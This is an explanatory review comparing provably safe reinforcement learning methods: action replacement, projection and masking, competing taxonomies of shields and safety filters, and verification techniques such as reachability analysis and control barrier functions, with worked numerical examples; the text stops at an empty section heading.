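# Comparing Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods: Categories, Benchmarks and Fair Evaluation

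## What provable safety means in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and it usually repeats a bad action many times before its behaviour improves. This is harmless in a video game, but on a public road, in a power grid or beside a human worker, a single bad action can do lasting harm. Provably safe reinforcement learning places a verified check between the agent and its environment, so that the agent never executes an action that could lead to a forbidden state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the name for methods whose guarantee holds during training as well as in later use, which excludes methods that train an agent without restrictions and verify only the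 finished result.

### The learning problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state s, chooses an action a and receives the reward r(s, a). The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

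The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which assigns a probability to each action in a given state. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on.

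Actions can be discrete (turn left, turn right, wait) or continuous (any motor torque between two limits). With a handful of discrete actions, an agent can compare all their Q-values and take the action with the highest, and a safety check can test each action in turn. Continuous actions can't be checked one by one because there are infinitely many of them. Most algorithms for continuous control therefore train two neural networks together, an actor that represents the policy and a critic that estimates values.

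Algorithms also differ in the experience they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm uses only actions that its current policy chose. An off-policy algorithm can use actions from any source, including older versions of the policy and human demonstrations. This difference matters for safety methods, because a safety check can make the executed action differ from the one the policy chose. Four algorithms come up again and again:

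- DQN (deep Q-network) is off-policy and works with discrete actions. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy and handles both kinds of action. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to gather a batch of experience and make several passes over it, while a clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value.
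- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy and works with continuous actions. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced it to curb the tendency of critics to overestimate values; it trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy and mostly serves continuous control. It learns a randomised policy together with a Q-function, and adds a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps exploring.

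### Soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees

The return that an agent maximizes does not forbid any state, so designers have to add safety to the problem, and they can do so more or less strictly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes a safety requirement as a function c of the state, the action and the disturbance that must not exceed zero. It then distinguishes three levels of safety by how strictly this constraint must hold.

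A soft constraint only encourages the agent to follow the rule. The designer either subtracts a penalty from the reward when c exceeds zero or requires the expected total of c over an episode to stay below a threshold. Suppose a delivery robot earns 2 extra points per trip by taking a shortcut and loses 100 points if it crashes. If the shortcut leads to a crash once in a hundred trips, the robot still gains an average of 1 point per trip, so a well-trained agent will take it. A large enough penalty would make the shortcut a net loss, but the agent would still have to crash to learn that. An advantage of soft methods, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, is that they need no model of the system. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the limit on the expected total of c as one of the most popular formulations. The survey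 lists no theoretical safety guarantee, either during training or after convergence, for several of the best-known algorithms that use this formulation, including constrained policy optimization and a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty weight.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, c stays at or below zero with probability at least p. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one method that models the system with a Gaussian process, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and then filters the agent's actions so that the constraint holds on that model with a certain probability. The strength of a guarantee depends on whether p refers to one step or a whole episode. If p is 0.999 per step, the chance of no violation over 1,000 independent steps is only about 37 percent, and training runs are usually much longer. Wachi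 and colleagues list a stricter form, the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time in the episode. They add that it is hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so a limit on it also limits that probability.

Under a hard guarantee, c stays at or below zero at every step. An early example is a safety shield that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018. They wrote the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, and turned the rules into an automaton. They then used the automaton to determine which of its proposed moves the agent could execute in a grid world.

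The boundary between the upper two grades is less clear than their definitions suggest. Krasowski and colleagues' survey classifies SafeLayer, a 2018 method by Dalal and colleagues, as probabilistic. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists it under constraints that hold with probability 1 and describes it as safe both during training and after convergence. The surveys differ in the same way on earlier methods by Turchetta and colleagues (2016) and Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017). Such methods learn part of their safety model from data, so their safety is certain only if that part is correct. The surveys probably differ because only Wachi and colleagues assume it is. *ProSh* (2025) is a newer borderline case. It claims strict safety during training, but its formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned backup critic.

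Hard guarantees are not always worthwhile, because they require an accurate model and make the system more cautious than it strictly needs to be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them where even one violation would be catastrophic, such as a vehicle collision or a breach of attitude limits in aerospace or voltage limits in power systems. According to the review, soft constraints are appropriate for work in simulation, for mere preferences and for recoverable violations, such as briefly going too fast. It advises combining soft shaping during training with a hard filter during execution. That seems reasonable when training takes place in a simulator, but an agent that learns on a physical machine needs the filter from its first step.

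### The safety function and the verified sets

A safety guarantee for a learned policy can come from verifying the policy for all possible states or from checking each action while the policy runs. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours checking actions when the guarantee must be hard and the environment changes. Checking actions is also preferable during training, because every learning update changes the policy and a proof about it would soon be out of date. A proof about an action in a given state still holds after the update, since it doesn't depend on which policy proposed the action.

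The formal treatment begins with what counts as safe. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect five meanings of the word, including obedience to human desires and the ability to get back to any state from any other. Provable safety uses a narrower one. People specify which states are acceptable, and the system must never leave them. Call this set of acceptable states S_safe. The safety function φ(s, a) returns 1 if a verifier has proved action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Two further sets follow from it:

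- the verified action set A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}, which contains every action that the safety function accepts in state s;
- the verified state set S_φ = {s : φ(s, a) = 1 for at least one a}, which contains every state with at least one verified action.

A state can satisfy the safety constraints even when a later violation is unavoidable. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second each second. Ten metres from the wall, the car has not hit anything, so its state belongs to S_safe, but no action can prevent the crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by defining an action as safe if some policy, applied from the next step onwards, satisfies the constraints at all later times. A_safe(s) denotes the set of all actions that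 are safe in this sense.

The verified actions form a subset of the truly safe ones, A_φ(s) ⊆ A_safe(s) ⊆ A, because verification must cover every condition that cannot be ruled out. Suppose the road might be wet, so the verifier assumes a deceleration of only 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 40 metres. If the car is 41 metres from the wall, keeping its current speed for a tenth of a second would bring it to 39 metres. The verifier therefore rejects this action, even though it would be safe on a dry road.

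A verifier computes a set of possible next states that contains every state the action could actually lead to. If this set contains no bad state, the action is safe and the verifier can accept it. If the set does contain a bad state, the verifier must reject the action, even though the action may be safe. Computational simplifications rule out more safe actions. As Markgraf and colleagues note, researchers commonly represent safe sets by simple convex shapes, such as polytopes or ellipsoids, that fit inside the true set, so any safe action between the shape and the true boundary is also rejected. Any such exclusion of safe actions is called conservatism.

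### Why a verified start is enough

Krasowski and colleagues' central proposition is that if the system starts in a verified state, some sequence of verified actions keeps it in S_safe until the end of the episode. The proof requires that whenever the safety function gives φ(s, a) = 1, every next state s′ that the model allows lies in S_safe and has at least one verified action. The last state of a finite episode only needs to lie in S_safe, because no further action follows.

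The proof goes by induction over the steps t = 0, 1, …, p, where p is the last step. The claim is that the state at step t lies in S_safe and, if t < p, has a verified action.

1. At t = 0 the claim holds by assumption, because the system starts in S_φ, and every state in S_φ lies in S_safe and has a verified action.
2. Suppose that the claim holds at some step t < p. Let the agent take any verified action a. Since φ(s, a) = 1, every possible next state lies in S_safe and, unless it is the last, has a verified action. The claim therefore holds at step t + 1.

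By induction it holds at every step. Step 2 works for *any* verified action, so the agent can choose freely among them, and a badly trained or untrained policy gets the same protection as a good one. The proof does not cover a system that starts outside S_φ. The car 30 metres from the wall may well stop in time, but nobody has shown that it will. The proof also does not guarantee that the agent completes its task, since a robot that never moves may satisfy the proposition.

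The property used in step 2 looks circular, because an action counts as verified only if verified actions exist later. A verifier can resolve this by working backwards from the last step if the episode is finite, but it needs a control invariant set if the episode is endless. This is a set of states in which some control can always keep the system under any allowed disturbance.

### What the proof assumes

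The induction is short, but it is difficult to ensure that "every next state that the model allows" includes what really happens. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. In provably safe reinforcement learning, the guarantees depend mostly on three assumptions.

First, the model must cover the real behaviour of the system. Control engineers call such a model conformant. It may be much simpler than reality, which makes verification faster, but its predicted outcomes must always include the real one, and it must leave out nothing relevant to safety. A model of the car that ignores wet roads is not conformant, so a proof based on it does not hold in the rain. Krasowski and colleagues also assume that the dynamics do not change over time, so the proof does not cover a part that wears out unless the model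 already allows for the wear. They conclude that provably safe methods do not apply where nobody has a conformant model.

Disturbances must also have a known bound. If gusts of wind push a drone with at most some fixed force, a verifier can compute every position the drone might reach. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, arbitrarily strong ones are possible, though unlikely, so no finite region contains every outcome and the guarantee can only be probabilistic. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues still includes some methods originally presented for unbounded disturbances, because they would be provably safe if a bound existed. Learning the bound from measurements can reduce conservatism, but a gust stronger than any recorded may exceed the learned bound.

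The third assumption is that the verifier receives the true state, or an estimate with a known maximum error. If a sensor reads 41 metres with an error of at most 1 metre, the verifier can check the action for every distance from 40 to 42 metres and accept it only if it passes for all of them. This check does not cover obstacles that the sensors miss altogether. Krasowski and colleagues set such partial observability aside and mention particle filtering as a way to handle it. However, a particle filter produces a weighted sample of likely states, which on its own supports a probabilistic claim rather than a hard one.

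### Legal safety

A stationary car cannot prevent the driver behind from ramming it. If S_safe excluded every collision and the model allowed other drivers to do anything, hardly any state on a public road would have a verified action, so the verified state set would be nearly empty.

Designers therefore often weaken the specification to legal safety, which requires that the system not cause a violation but does not count harm that others inevitably cause. The related notion of passive safety, common in robotics, requires that the robot be at rest when a collision happens. Krasowski and colleagues cite a proof of legal safety for autonomous driving by Pek and colleagues (2020) and a robotics example by Bouraine and colleagues (2012). Weakening the specification makes proofs possible in traffic, but a car with no violations of legal safety may still have been in collisions. The specification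 must also define fault precisely enough for a computer to check, which traffic law does not always do.

### A running example

The methods for enforcing the check are easiest to compare when the action is a single number. In this example, the action is the position of a car's combined pedal, from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), so A = [−1, 1]. In the current state, another vehicle is close ahead, and the safety function accepts only the actions in A_φ(s) = [−1, 0.2]. Actions slightly above 0.2 may also be safe, but the verifier cannot prove it. The untrained agent draws its action uniformly from [−1, 1]. The verified interval has length 1.2 out of 2, so 60 percent of the agent's proposals pass the check and 40 percent fail. This time the agent proposes 0.8.

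The component that deals with such a proposal is the safeguard, which parts of the literature call a shield or a safety filter. It can work in one of three ways:

- Action replacement swaps 0.8 for a verified action that need not resemble it, such as a random draw from [−1, 0.2] or the command of a failsafe controller, a verified backup that might simply brake.
- Action projection moves 0.8 to the closest verified action, which is 0.2.
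- Action masking lets the agent choose only from [−1, 0.2] in the first place, so that the proposal of 0.8 never arises.

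## How the methods are classified

Krasowski and colleagues sorted provably safe methods into replacement, projection and masking, based on how each one adapts the agent's action. These categories do not depend on how the verifier proves an action safe, so all three can use the same safety function. In principle, this lets a researcher compare the categories while keeping everything else the same.

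The survey also distinguishes discrete from continuous action spaces. This matters most for masking, because a mask over a continuous action space has to represent the verified actions as a set.

By definition, a replacement action depends only on the state, whereas a projected action also depends on the action the agent proposed. Some methods do not fit this distinction neatly. When a proposed action fails the safety check, a method by Shao and colleagues (2021) samples actions near it and executes the verified sample closest to the proposed action. A failsafe controller takes over only if no sample passes. Krasowski and colleagues classify the method as replacement, although it behaves much like an approximate projection.

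### How the survey was made

Krasowski and colleagues searched the Scopus and IEEE Xplore databases for English-language papers with "reinforcement learning" in the title or abstract. The title also had to contain "learning" and a word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". The search returned 620 unique papers. The team selected 160 by title and abstract and kept 47 after a closer reading. Their overview of applications lists 21 of these under replacement, 16 under projection and 10 under masking.

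The survey leaves out methods that only verify a policy after training, such as those of Bastani and colleagues (2018) and Schmidt and colleagues (2021). It focuses on model-free algorithms, in which the agent doesn't use a model of the environment to improve its policy. The search terms also exclude other work, probably by accident, because control engineers can write about safeguards without putting "learning" in the title. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such safeguards, appeared too late for the survey, whose newest papers date from 2023, but the search would have missed it anyway.

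The survey requires methods to be safe during training, but it includes Bastani's model predictive shield (2021), which works alongside a policy that has already finished training. The survey's table marks it as "deployment only". The shield presumably qualified because it checks each action while the policy runs, which would also work during training.

### Category and action space

Twenty of the 47 papers present methods that are not tied to one application. Krasowski and colleagues add a continuous masking method of their own, which makes 21. Sorted by category and action space, they look like this:

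| Category | Discrete actions | Continuous actions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Projection | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Masking | 3 | 1 (the survey's own) | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 15 | 21 |

Apart from the survey's own method, neither column contains both projection and masking. Comparing published results for these two categories therefore also means comparing continuous with discrete control. One example is Wang's (2022) study of autonomous driving, in which her discrete masking agent did worse at reaching its goal than her continuous projection agent. The masking agent had only three actions to choose from, and Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference.

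The gap in the table reflects the methods' requirements as well as researchers' choices about what to study. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is hard to define for discrete actions such as "turn left", "wait" and "turn right". Masking requires knowing a large part of the verified action set, which is easy for a short list of actions and hard for a continuous range.

A method's category also correlates with how it verifies actions. Five of the six discrete methods rely on model checking or theorem proving, two ways of proving statements in formal logic. Control barrier functions turn limits on the state into limits on the action, and all three methods built on them use projection. Set-based reachability analysis, which encloses all possible next states in a geometric set, is the only approach that appears in all three categories, and the only masking method that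 uses it is the survey's own.

Two 2022 papers by Selim and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison in this record. Both use set-based reachability analysis and test on a quadrotor and a mobile robot, but one replaces unsafe actions while the other projects them. However, only the replacement agent is trained with an adaption penalty, an amount subtracted from its reward whenever the safeguard intervenes, so a difference in their results could come from the penalty alone.

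### Changing the objective or the exploration

In an older scheme, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides all safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. According to Gu and colleagues, changes to the objective include optimising for the worst case and adding constraints to the return. Changes to exploration use outside knowledge or a measure of risk to guide the agent.

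A verifier's model is outside knowledge, so replacement, projection and masking all change exploration. The scheme therefore cannot help anyone choose between them. Unlike the three categories, though, it shows that six of the 21 methods in the table also change the objective, because they use an adaption penalty. If one of these six learns faster than another method, the cause may be the penalty rather than the way it adapts actions.

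*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses three groups: shaping the reward, constraining a second cost function, and shielding, which blocks unsafe actions at runtime. This divides the objective half of the older scheme more finely but still puts all provably safe methods in one group. Gu and colleagues classify methods by whether the agent learns with a model of its environment. This is awkward for provably safe methods because they often pair a model-free agent with a verifier that needs a model.

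### Before or after the agent's choice

Researchers usually classify shields by whether they act before or after the agent chooses an action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described both types in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the preprint of the 2018 shield paper. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the chosen action and overrides it only if it is unsafe.

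Their example is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres flow in per second and none may flow out, so opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres risks an overflow. Above 93 litres, a preemptive shield removes "open" from the agent's list of actions, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose "open" but keeps the valve closed. The water level changes in the same way under both shields, which differ only in what the agent chose and can learn from.

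The two positions can share a safety check. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the states from which the system can always avoid a violation, and decide only in the last step whether the shield outputs every action that stays among those states or just one. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) obtains a post-posed shield in the same way, by taking one action from the preemptive shield's list. Someone comparing the methods can therefore change only the position and attribute any difference to learning.

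The position also determines which learning algorithms can be used. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces TEMPESTPY, a software package that offers both kinds of shield. Its preemptive version needs an algorithm that accepts a mask, while its post-posed version works with any algorithm but may bias learning when it corrects actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that masked versions of PPO and DQN exist, so these two algorithms can be used with either kind of shield.

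However, classifying methods by position groups replacement with projection. If the agent proposes an action of 0.8, full braking at −1 and a slight correction to 0.2 are both post-posed responses, although they affect the agent very differently. Könighofer and colleagues recommend that a post-posed shield choose an action similar to the original, which makes it more like projection but leaves it in the same class.

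Masking and replacement can also be very similar. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the ranking covers every action, a masked agent that always picks its highest-ranked allowed action would make the same choice. Krasowski and colleagues classify the paper only as replacement, though its preemptive version is masking by their own definition.

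### Using the shape of the safe set or its constraints

Markgraf and colleagues classify safeguards by the information they require about the verified action set. Some require its shape in advance, often to compute its centre or points on its boundary. These include methods that move unsafe actions into the interior of the set and methods that sample from it. Others, including closest-point projection, work directly with the safety constraints, which may come from a control barrier function or from a predictive filter that plans a few steps ahead.

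This split draws attention to conservatism, because methods that need the shape of the safe set typically rely on a simplified version of it. If such a method earns less reward than a projection method, the cause may be the simplified set rather than the way the method adapts actions. However, the split does not show what happens to a rejected action. It also has no obvious place for failsafe replacement, which needs only a safety check on the proposed action and a backup to execute.

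### Monitors, fallbacks and interventions

Control engineers tend to describe a safeguard by its components. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a safety filter as three components: a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides unsafe proposals. The intervention can switch to the fallback, which corresponds to failsafe replacement, or solve an optimisation problem for the closest acceptable action, which corresponds to projection. Masking doesn't fit this definition because a masked agent never proposes an unsafe action for the filter to override.

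This view usefully separates how often a safeguard intervenes from what it does when it intervenes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares three filters by the set of states in which each leaves the original action unchanged. A filter with a larger set interferes less while keeping its own guarantee. The categories of Krasowski and colleagues cannot capture this difference, because two replacement methods with the same fallback could still intervene at very different rates.

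Not every review separates how a method assesses safety from how it changes an action. *Physical AI* (2026) lists reachability-based filters, predictive filters and command projection as the main approaches, and describes them as differing in how they assess safety. But projection is a way of changing an action, and a predictive filter can use it too. Wabersich and Zeilinger's (2021) filter does so by searching for the closest action from which a safe plan exists.

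### Three methods under each scheme

The schemes differ most visibly in how they classify the same method. The table shows how each scheme classifies the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, Bastani's model predictive shield, and a method for power systems by Tabas and Zhang (2022). Where no source has classified a method under a scheme, the entry is based on that scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Alshiekh and colleagues' shield | Bastani's model predictive shield | Tabas and Zhang's method |
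| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action adaptation (Krasowski and colleagues) | Replacement | Replacement | Masking |
| Objective or exploration (García and Fernández) | Exploration | Neither, if used only after training | Exploration |
| Position (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Both versions exist | After the choice | Before if it masks, after if it moves proposals |
| Shape or constraints (Markgraf and colleagues) | No clear place | Constraints | Shape |
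| Filter components (*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*) | Filter in its post-posed version | Filter that switches to a fallback | Filter only if it moves proposals |

Tabas and Zhang's method is the hardest to classify. Krasowski and colleagues count it as masking, but Markgraf and colleagues describe it as mapping unsafe actions into the interior of the safe set. That description suggests a continuous action space, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's remark that existing work considers masking only for discrete actions. Someone who relied on the label alone could put the method in the wrong group or overlook existing work on continuous masking.

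### The same word for different things

"Safety filter" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Markgraf and colleagues use it for closest-point projection. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses it for both projection and replacement, and gives the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues as an example. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* likewise counts model predictive shielding as a safety filter.

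Methods called "shields" differ in the strength of their guarantees, and of the three kinds described here, only the classical shield gives a hard guarantee. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, contrast classical shields, which never allow a bad state, with δ-shields, which block an action only if it raises the risk of reaching a bad state by more than a chosen factor. They point out that δ-shields guarantee no overall level of safety, because a policy can take several individually acceptable risks that together exceed the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use sampled data to construct a shield that keeps the probability of a violation below a limit, but only with a stated confidence.

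Even the term "projection" is ambiguous. Suppose an agent chooses left, right and wait with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and left is unsafe. Heck and colleagues would set the probability of left to zero and rescale the others to 0.6 and 0.4, which they call projection. This calculation doesn't use any distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues use it for discrete masking.

The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" are the most likely to cause a wrong conclusion. Könighofer and colleagues use them for shields that act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) instead uses "pre-shield" for a shield that acts during training and "post-shield" for one that acts only after training. It reports that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones. A reader who knew only the first meaning would take this as evidence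 that masking works better than replacement, but the experiment compared shielding an agent while it learns with adding the shield afterwards.

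## How actions are verified as safe

Replacement, projection and masking can all use the same safety function, but how that function is built limits which of them are practical. Krasowski and colleagues describe two basic approaches. In the first, the verifier computes a control invariant set in advance, then checks at each step that every possible next state lies inside it. In the second, the verifier predicts several steps ahead while the agent acts, and accepts an action if the predicted states stay in S_safe until the episode ends or until they enter a set already known to be safe. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so an answer can't be stored for each one and part of the check usually has to run during operation.

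### Model checking

Model checking suits small, discrete problems. Before operation, software turns a rule in linear temporal logic into an automaton and combines it with a finite model of the environment. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank example, the combined state would include the time since the valve opened as well as the water level, because the level alone doesn't show whether the valve may close yet. The software marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks states in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. During operation, the verifier accepts actions that can't lead to a marked state.

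This method can handle rules about order and timing, which most of the other methods cannot easily express. It also works for nonlinear systems if a small number of discrete states can represent them. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. The computation needed for the online check grows only linearly with the number of states, but exponentially with the length of the formula. The method is conservative when each discrete state stands for a range of real states, because it treats the whole range as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

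### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability models safety as a game between a controller that keeps the system out of a forbidden region and a disturbance that pushes the system toward it. The inputs are the dynamics, the forbidden region and a bound on the disturbance. Before operation, a solver covers the state space with a grid and computes, for each grid point, how far from the forbidden region the controller can keep the system in the worst case. During operation, the safeguard looks up this value and leaves the agent's actions unchanged until the state reaches the border of the verified set. It then executes the action that moves the state away from the border most effectively.

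The forbidden region can have any shape and the dynamics can be nonlinear. Little conservatism remains apart from the assumed disturbance bound and the coarseness of the grid. However, the required computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 100 million points in four dimensions and a trillion in six. Krasowski and colleagues consider the method infeasible beyond four dimensions, and even their simplified quadrotor, which flies only in a vertical plane, has six.

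### Set-based reachability and control invariant sets

Set-based reachability avoids the grid by following a single set of states forward from the current state. It needs a model and bounds on the initial state, the model error and the disturbance. Most of the computation happens during operation, when the verifier encloses all states the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. The enclosure is often a zonotope, which is the set of all points c + Gβ where each entry of β lies between −1 and 1. Here c is the centre, and the columns of the matrix G are called generators.

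For most set shapes, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of dimensions. The method handles nonlinear systems and reach-avoid specifications, which require the system to reach a target without entering a forbidden region. Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it on a physical F1TENTH small-scale racing car. The method is conservative because it encloses a possibly curved set in a simple shape, and the excess can build up from step to step. Unlike Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, it also cannot represent arbitrary non-convex sets.

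The verifier doesn't need long predictions if it has a control invariant set, which is a set of states that a controller can always keep the system inside. For a car that can always brake at 5 m/s², one such set contains every state in which the car is at least v²/10 metres from the wall, where v is its speed in metres per second. Braking reduces the distance to the wall and the required stopping distance by the same amount, so a braking car never leaves the set. Given a model, a disturbance bound and the safety constraints, software computes the set and a controller that keeps the system inside it. During operation, the verifier only has to predict one step and check that the predicted set lies inside the invariant set.

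Krasowski and colleagues used an algorithm by Schäfer and colleagues (2023) that can compute these sets for high-dimensional nonlinear systems. But their own check needed the set as a list of inequalities, and converting it to that form took too much computation in higher dimensions. The method is conservative if the computed set is much smaller than the largest possible one, for example because the software used a simple shape or a worst-case linear model.

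### One containment check in full

Suppose that a drone must stay above a triangular yard with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5), measured in metres. Its state is its position s = (x, y), and an action a moves it by up to 2 metres. Wind adds a displacement Gβ, where the two generators are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.1). The yard is the region Cs ≤ q:

- −x ≤ 0
- −y ≤ 0
- x + y ≤ 5

The rows of C are therefore (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and q = (0, 0, 5). The yard is a control invariant set because, from any point in it, the drone can fly up to 2 metres towards (1.5, 1.5) and end up farther from every edge than the wind can push it.

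The drone is at (2, 2) and the agent proposes a = (1, −0.5). Without wind, the drone would arrive at c = (3, 1.5), the centre of the reachable set. The verifier tests whether Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q holds in every row. Here |CG| contains the absolute values of the entries of CG, and multiplying it by 1, a vector of ones, sums each row.

The rows of CG are (−0.2, −0.3), (−0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2), so the sums of their absolute values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Each sum is the furthest the wind can push the drone towards the corresponding side of the yard. The absolute values are necessary because each entry of β can be 1 or −1, whichever is worse for that row.

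| Side of the yard | Cc | Wind margin | Total | Limit q | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −x ≤ 0 | −3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 | Pass |
| −y ≤ 0 | −1.5 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0 | Pass |
| x + y ≤ 5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 5 | Fail |

The verifier rejects the action because the worst gust would carry the drone to (3.5, 1.6), just outside the yard, although the drone would stay inside in calm weather. If the agent proposes (1, −0.7) instead, the centre is (3, 1.3) and the totals are −2.5, −1.0 and 4.9, so the action passes.

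The zonotope lies inside the region if and only if the inequality holds in every row, so the check adds no conservatism of its own. Any conservatism comes from a reachable set that is too large or a region that is too small.

Because the drone's motion is linear in the action, the same inequalities define the whole set of verified actions. With c = s + a and s = (2, 2), they become a₁ ≥ −1.5, a₂ ≥ −1.7 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.4, together with the 2-metre limit.

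### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The method requires a control-affine system, ṡ = m(s) + b(s)a, in which the action enters linearly although the state need not. An action is safe if

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h can decrease, but its maximum rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h cannot decrease.

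For example, a robot is d metres from a wall, and its action a is its speed towards the wall in m/s. It must stay at least 1 metre away, so h = d − 1, and the designer chooses α(h) = 0.5h. The condition then becomes a ≤ 0.5(d − 1). The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 5 metres away, at up to 0.5 m/s from 2 metres and not at all from 1 metre. If a disturbance can add up to 0.1 m/s to its speed, each limit falls by 0.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 1 metre.

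During operation, the verifier only has to evaluate one inequality that is linear in the action. Finding h beforehand is harder. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation this requires can grow exponentially with the dimension of the system, and that moving obstacles make the search more difficult. Barrier functions are usually applied to reach-avoid specifications, although Li and colleagues (2019) constructed one from temporal-logic rules. The choice of α also affects how conservative the check is. With α(h) = 2h, the robot could approach at 8 m/s from 5 metres away, which would be safe if it can change speed instantly, as the model assumes.

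### Robust model predictive control

At every step, robust model predictive control searches for a safe plan of L actions that starts with the proposed action. It requires a model, limits on states and actions, a disturbance bound and a control invariant terminal set M. The proposed action is safe if some plan keeps every predicted state in S_safe and ends in M under all allowed disturbances. The same conditions can serve as constraints in a search for the closest safe action. If the search fails at a later step, the safeguard can follow the rest of the last successful plan until the system reaches M or a new search succeeds.

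Most of the computation happens during operation and increases with the length of the plan. A short plan requires less computation but can be very conservative. Suppose that M contains only stationary cars, and that a car travels at 20 m/s and can reliably brake at 5 m/s². It needs four seconds to stop, which is 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. With a plan of only 30 steps, the verifier would reject every action, even if the nearest wall were a kilometre away.

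The method handles reach-avoid specifications and, in some versions, measurement errors. For fast systems, it often works only with linear models. Moving obstacles are also difficult because the terminal set may change over time. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include them without losing the safety proof.

### Theorem proving

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. An engineer writes the model, the rule and a condition under which each action is allowed. A theorem prover then helps show that the rule always holds if the system obeys these conditions. For the car that can brake at 5 m/s² and decides every tenth of a second, the condition for keeping its speed is d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1v, which is 42 metres at 20 m/s. The proof covers every distance and speed, so the verifier only has to evaluate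 this inequality during operation.

Fulton and Platzer (2018) call the program that tests these conditions a controller monitor and pair it with a model monitor, which compares the last observed transition with the model. If the car brakes fully and slows by only 3 m/s², the model monitor detects that the assumption of 5 m/s² is wrong. Their method is provably safe if the initial model is correct. In a 2019 paper, they start with several models and need at least one to be correct at all times.

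The applications in Krasowski and colleagues' survey all use discrete actions. The survey doesn't state how quickly the required effort grows, but most of that effort presumably goes into the proof, which usually needs an expert. The method is conservative where the engineer's condition is stricter than necessary, perhaps because a simpler condition was easier to prove.

### Requirements and costs compared

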